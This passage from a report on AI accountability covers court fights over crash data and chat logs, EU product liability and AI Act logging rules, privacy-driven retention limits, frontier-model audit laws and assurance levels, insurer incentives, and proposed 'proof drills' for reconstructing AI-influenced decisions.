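It is unclear how much the dispute over the data affected these sums. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had used a story of destroyed evidence to inflame the jury. It quoted the plaintiffs' expert, who had told the press that jurors understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. But this was the expert's impression, and the plaintiffs had also based their case for punitive damages on earlier accidents involving Autopilot.

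Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to overturn it, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Bloom's sanctions order concerned data that Tesla already had. It did not create a general duty for carmakers to record crashes, and it did not treat a missing record as proof of a defect.

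The plaintiffs also depended on a second copy that could easily have been lost. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask their insurer to hold a wrecked car until they know what happened, because the insurer will probably write it off. Keeping the car may no longer be enough. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a similar crash today.

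### Chat logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had infringed its copyright by using its articles to train AI models. Logs of ChatGPT's answers could help show how often it reproduced those articles, but the logs contained private conversations of people uninvolved in the lawsuit.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts. The duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025.

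The next dispute was about handing over the logs. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and account numbers reduces the risk to users but doesn't eliminate it, because people often describe themselves, their families or their employers in conversations.

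A sample suits this kind of question. If ChatGPT reproduced a newspaper article in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples. Sampling would not have helped in the Tesla case, where the plaintiffs needed the data from one particular crash.

These orders settled what OpenAI had to preserve and produce for this lawsuit. They did not decide whether it had infringed copyright, and they did not require AI companies in general to keep their users' conversations.

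### Withheld evidence under the EU Product Liability Directive

European lawmakers have gone further than the Florida court on withheld evidence. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It lets people claim compensation for death and injury, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data they never use for work.

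The firm with the misdirected contract could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim and a business's financial losses do not qualify. Suppose instead that an AI controller runs the boiler in someone's home, and one night the water overheats and scalds her. A claim would go through these steps:

1. The owner presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. She asks the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.
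3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it has, the court presumes that the controller was defective.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

The presumption covers only the defect. The owner still has to prove that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, although separate presumptions in the directive can help her with causation.

The manufacturer's position therefore depends on what it recorded and what it discloses.

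| Manufacturer | If the controller worked properly | If the controller failed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps good logs and discloses them | It can show, for example, that the owner overrode the temperature limit | The logs help the owner prove her claim |
| Keeps good logs but withholds them | The court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer has to rebut this with other evidence | The court presumes a defect |
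| Never kept logs | It has little evidence of its own if the owner makes a strong case | The owner may be unable to prove a defect unless another presumption applies |

The last row shows where the rule is weak. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that never kept logs has not withheld them. Under this rule alone, a manufacturer that expects to be frequently at fault might still prefer not to keep records.

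Two further presumptions reduce that incentive. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. The directive's introductory text applies this to products that lack a means of logging required by law. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. But a simple product that isn't legally required to keep logs might fall under neither presumption.

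The directive also differs from the Florida ruling on intent. Bloom refused the severe sanctions because she found too little evidence of intentional conduct. The directive presumes a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence, and its text does not mention bad faith. A company that honestly failed to find its own data could therefore face the presumption, though it might avoid or rebut it by producing the data later.

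Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. An individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country missed the deadline, its courts would therefore have to apply the existing rules until it passed its own law, interpreting those rules in line with the directive as far as possible. National courts also run disclosure in different ways, so the boiler's owner might get useful records sooner in one country than in another.

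### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Some of the logging requirements that the directive's presumption relies on come from the AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants and some that act as safety components in regulated products. An agent that only emails contracts would probably not count as high-risk.

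Article 19 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs that it controls. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep their logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. This split accounts for the fact that a firm using a hosted system may not control all the logs, but an investigator may then have to get records from two companies.

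The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. Article 12 does not list the fields that most systems must record. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

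Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act does not say which records would settle a particular claim. A recruitment system might log the time and score of every application but not which version of the job criteria the system used. An auditor could then see that the system rejected an applicant but not whether it had applied the right criteria.

The logging duties now start later than first planned, on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Until then, researchers cannot measure how well providers comply or whether the logs help anyone.

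Technical standards could fill in some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 deals with logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Both are unfinished. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard for the Act, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The committees writing these standards therefore have considerable influence over what an investigator will later find. If they require the time of an action but not its inputs, many providers will probably record only the time.

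The six-month minimum may also be too short for a product liability claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on sale. If the boiler's owner sues two years after the accident, a manufacturer that deleted its logs after six months may have met the minimum but lack the evidence to defend itself. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by keeping a compact record of safety-related events for longer than the full log.

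### Logs and data minimisation

Keeping logs for ten years can conflict with European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The mere possibility of a future lawsuit is a poor reason to keep every conversation a customer has had with an AI system.

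The GDPR still allows logging. An organisation may process personal data if a law requires it to, and it can refuse a request for erasure when it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. The AI Act's retention rule applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The two laws together do not set a single retention period, so an organisation has to justify one for each kind of record.

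For the document-handling agent, the firm might adopt a schedule like the one below. The periods are only an illustration.

| Record | Reason for keeping it | Ordinary deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, file hash, approval and policy version | To settle disputes about who received a document | After three years |
| Full prompts and answers | To find the cause of recent failures | After six months |
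| Copies of attachments | None, if the original is still in the client's folder | Not kept in the log |
| All records of a disputed email | To deal with the claim | When the dispute is over |

The last row describes a *legal hold*, in which the firm suspends normal deletion once it expects a dispute. A hold that covers one email affects few people, but the preservation order against OpenAI affected a very large number of users because the plaintiffs were looking for a pattern and did not know in advance which conversations would show it.

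Good indexes therefore protect privacy as well as helping investigators. If the firm can use an email's correlation identifier to find every record of it, it can preserve those records and delete the rest on schedule; otherwise, it may have to preserve everything. Tesla's search shows the opposite risk, that a company keeps the right data but fails to produce it.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

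American lawmakers have focused more on the companies that build *frontier* models (the most capable ones) than on the logs of individual AI systems. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers need some kind of record to write an incident report, but the Act does not specify what an agent should log.

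Other measures concern auditors and certifiers. Illinois SB 315 deals with independent audits of frontier developers. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and leading technology companies had signed it as a form of self-policing. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

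If a developer's systems never recorded approvals, an outside auditor can only report that those records are missing. Of these measures, only the AI Act directly requires systems to log their own operation, and it leaves most of the log fields unspecified.

Still, outside auditors can add credibility and scrutiny that a logging duty cannot. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. An outside auditor can also compare a company's logs with other evidence and ask why a field is missing. Using both measures would be stronger than using either alone, because the logging duty would give the auditor records to check.

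### Levels of assurance

Laws and contracts that require an audit need to say how thorough it must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, auditors take less of what the company gives them on trust and examine the organisation as a whole, whereas lower-level audits mainly reach conclusions about particular systems.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2, which involves more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

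An auditor working at AAL-4 should be able to rule out significant deception by the company. Because of Zhao and colleagues' proof about the limits of a company's own logs, the auditor would need records that the company does not write, or a way to show that no important activity could have bypassed its recording systems.

Brundage and colleagues therefore call on governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research and trials to make the two highest levels feasible and affordable. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, if an auditor approved a system because all email went through one gateway, the finding should lapse when an engineer adds a second route. To apply this rule, the company needs to log changes to the system as well as the system's actions.

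Companies usually pay their own auditors, so they can choose ones that are likely to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial relationships, and research into other ways of paying. The benefits of these levels are untested. Nobody can yet compare failure rates at companies with AAL-1 and AAL-4 audits, because no company has had an AAL-4 audit.

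### Buyers, insurers and funders

In an international report on research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Customers, insurers and funders can provide some of those incentives without a new law.

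| Lever | Who pays at first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | The supplier, which may pass the cost on in its price | Small customers have little bargaining power |
| Insurance terms | The insured firm, through its record-keeping and premiums | An insurer may refuse a claim over an unrelated gap in the records |
| Public funding | Taxpayers or donors | Companies may not adopt the tools |

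A contract can be more specific than a general law because the buyer knows what the system will do. The firm with the misdirected contract could ask its model supplier to:

- return a fixed version identifier with every answer
- give notice before changing the model, and keep the old weights available for a year
- keep its records of a disputed answer once the firm reports a problem
- hand over those records within an agreed time, in a format that the firm can search

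The last item matters because a company can hand over the records requested and still not help the people who asked for them. In a different fatal crash case, a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla for repeatedly failing to produce test documents and then producing them in a format that was "virtually useless to the plaintiffs" (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*).

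A small law firm is unlikely to get all these terms from a large AI company. A government department might, and its supplier could then offer the same features to other customers at little extra cost. This is a good reason to include such terms in public purchasing contracts, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. But if the terms require only an audit certificate, smaller customers may get no usable logs.

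Insurers have a more direct interest in records because they pay to investigate claims. Suppose a firm has four disputed claims a year, and each costs its insurer $10,000 to investigate. If good logs halve that cost, the insurer saves $20,000 a year and could offer the firm a discount of up to that amount. The firm would accept if the discount exceeded the cost of keeping the logs.

The insurer could instead make logs a condition of cover. This gives the firm a stronger incentive to keep them, but an honest mistake could leave it without cover. If a storage failure destroyed an hour of the authorization server's log, the insurer might refuse to pay for a loss that had nothing to do with authorization. A fairer clause would reduce the payment only if the missing record made the claim harder to settle.

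Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether. If they succeed, their policies will give firms no reason to keep better records of those risks. If an ordinary policy covers AI failures without mentioning them, the insurer may not ask about logs. A policy that explicitly covers AI failures would give the insurer and the firm a reason to discuss which records the insurer expects.

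Public money is best suited to work that many companies can use but none can profit from alone, such as a common log format, test cases for auditors, and software that finds missing fields in an agent's code. Funders could measure their effect by counting how many companies adopt the tools and checking whether investigators then settle more disputes or settle them faster. The case for all three levers currently rests mainly on economic reasoning and experience in other industries, not on measurements from AI companies.

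### Proof drills and the criticism of paperwork

One criticism of all these levers is that they will produce paperwork instead of safety. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as an active process of making things auditable. A company may reorganise its work around whatever an auditor can easily check. It might write a long AI policy, appoint a committee and collect signatures, while its agents still send emails without recording the recipient.

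In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations test their records by regularly picking one recent decision influenced by AI and trying to reconstruct it within a fixed time. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The resulting file should be short and clear enough for an independent reviewer to follow from beginning to end.

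Bouzoukas lists four parts for the file. For the misdirected contract, they might contain the following:

| Part | Contents for the misdirected contract |
|---|---|
| What happened | The employee's request, the agent's tool call, any approval and the delivery, each with a time |
| The system in force | The model version, instructions and settings on Tuesday, and who had approved the last change |
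| What the system relied on | The address-book entry that the search returned, and where that entry came from |
| Who was responsible, and what changed | The person in charge of reviewing the agent, the checks carried out, and any correction made afterwards |

If the firm cannot complete the file in time, Bouzoukas would have it name someone to fix the gap and then repeat the drill, rather than treat the failure as proof of wrongdoing. A regulator could use the same exercise during an inspection without auditing the whole system.

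The firm would bear the cost, mainly in staff time. A drill that took four people four hours each, at $60 an hour, would cost $960, so monthly drills would cost $11,520 a year. The first drill would expose a field that is missing from every record, but rarer problems could go unnoticed for much longer. If 5% of runs had incomplete logs, twelve drills on randomly chosen runs would have a 46% chance of including at least one of them.

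A firm could also turn the drill into another formality by choosing an easy case, so the regulator or an internal auditor should pick the case at random, preferably from an independent record such as the mail gateway's list. Picking from the agent's own log would miss any email that the agent had failed to log. Some drills should use older cases, because a test on last week's email cannot show whether the records will last a year.

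Bouzoukas reports no trial of proof drills, so it is unclear whether firms that run them detect failures sooner or settle disputes more often. But the drills show what share of cases staff reconstructed in time and which records were most often missing, and these results could answer the criticism about paperwork. A regulator could compare the results from before and after a firm changed its logging, which it could not do with a count of policies and signed forms.
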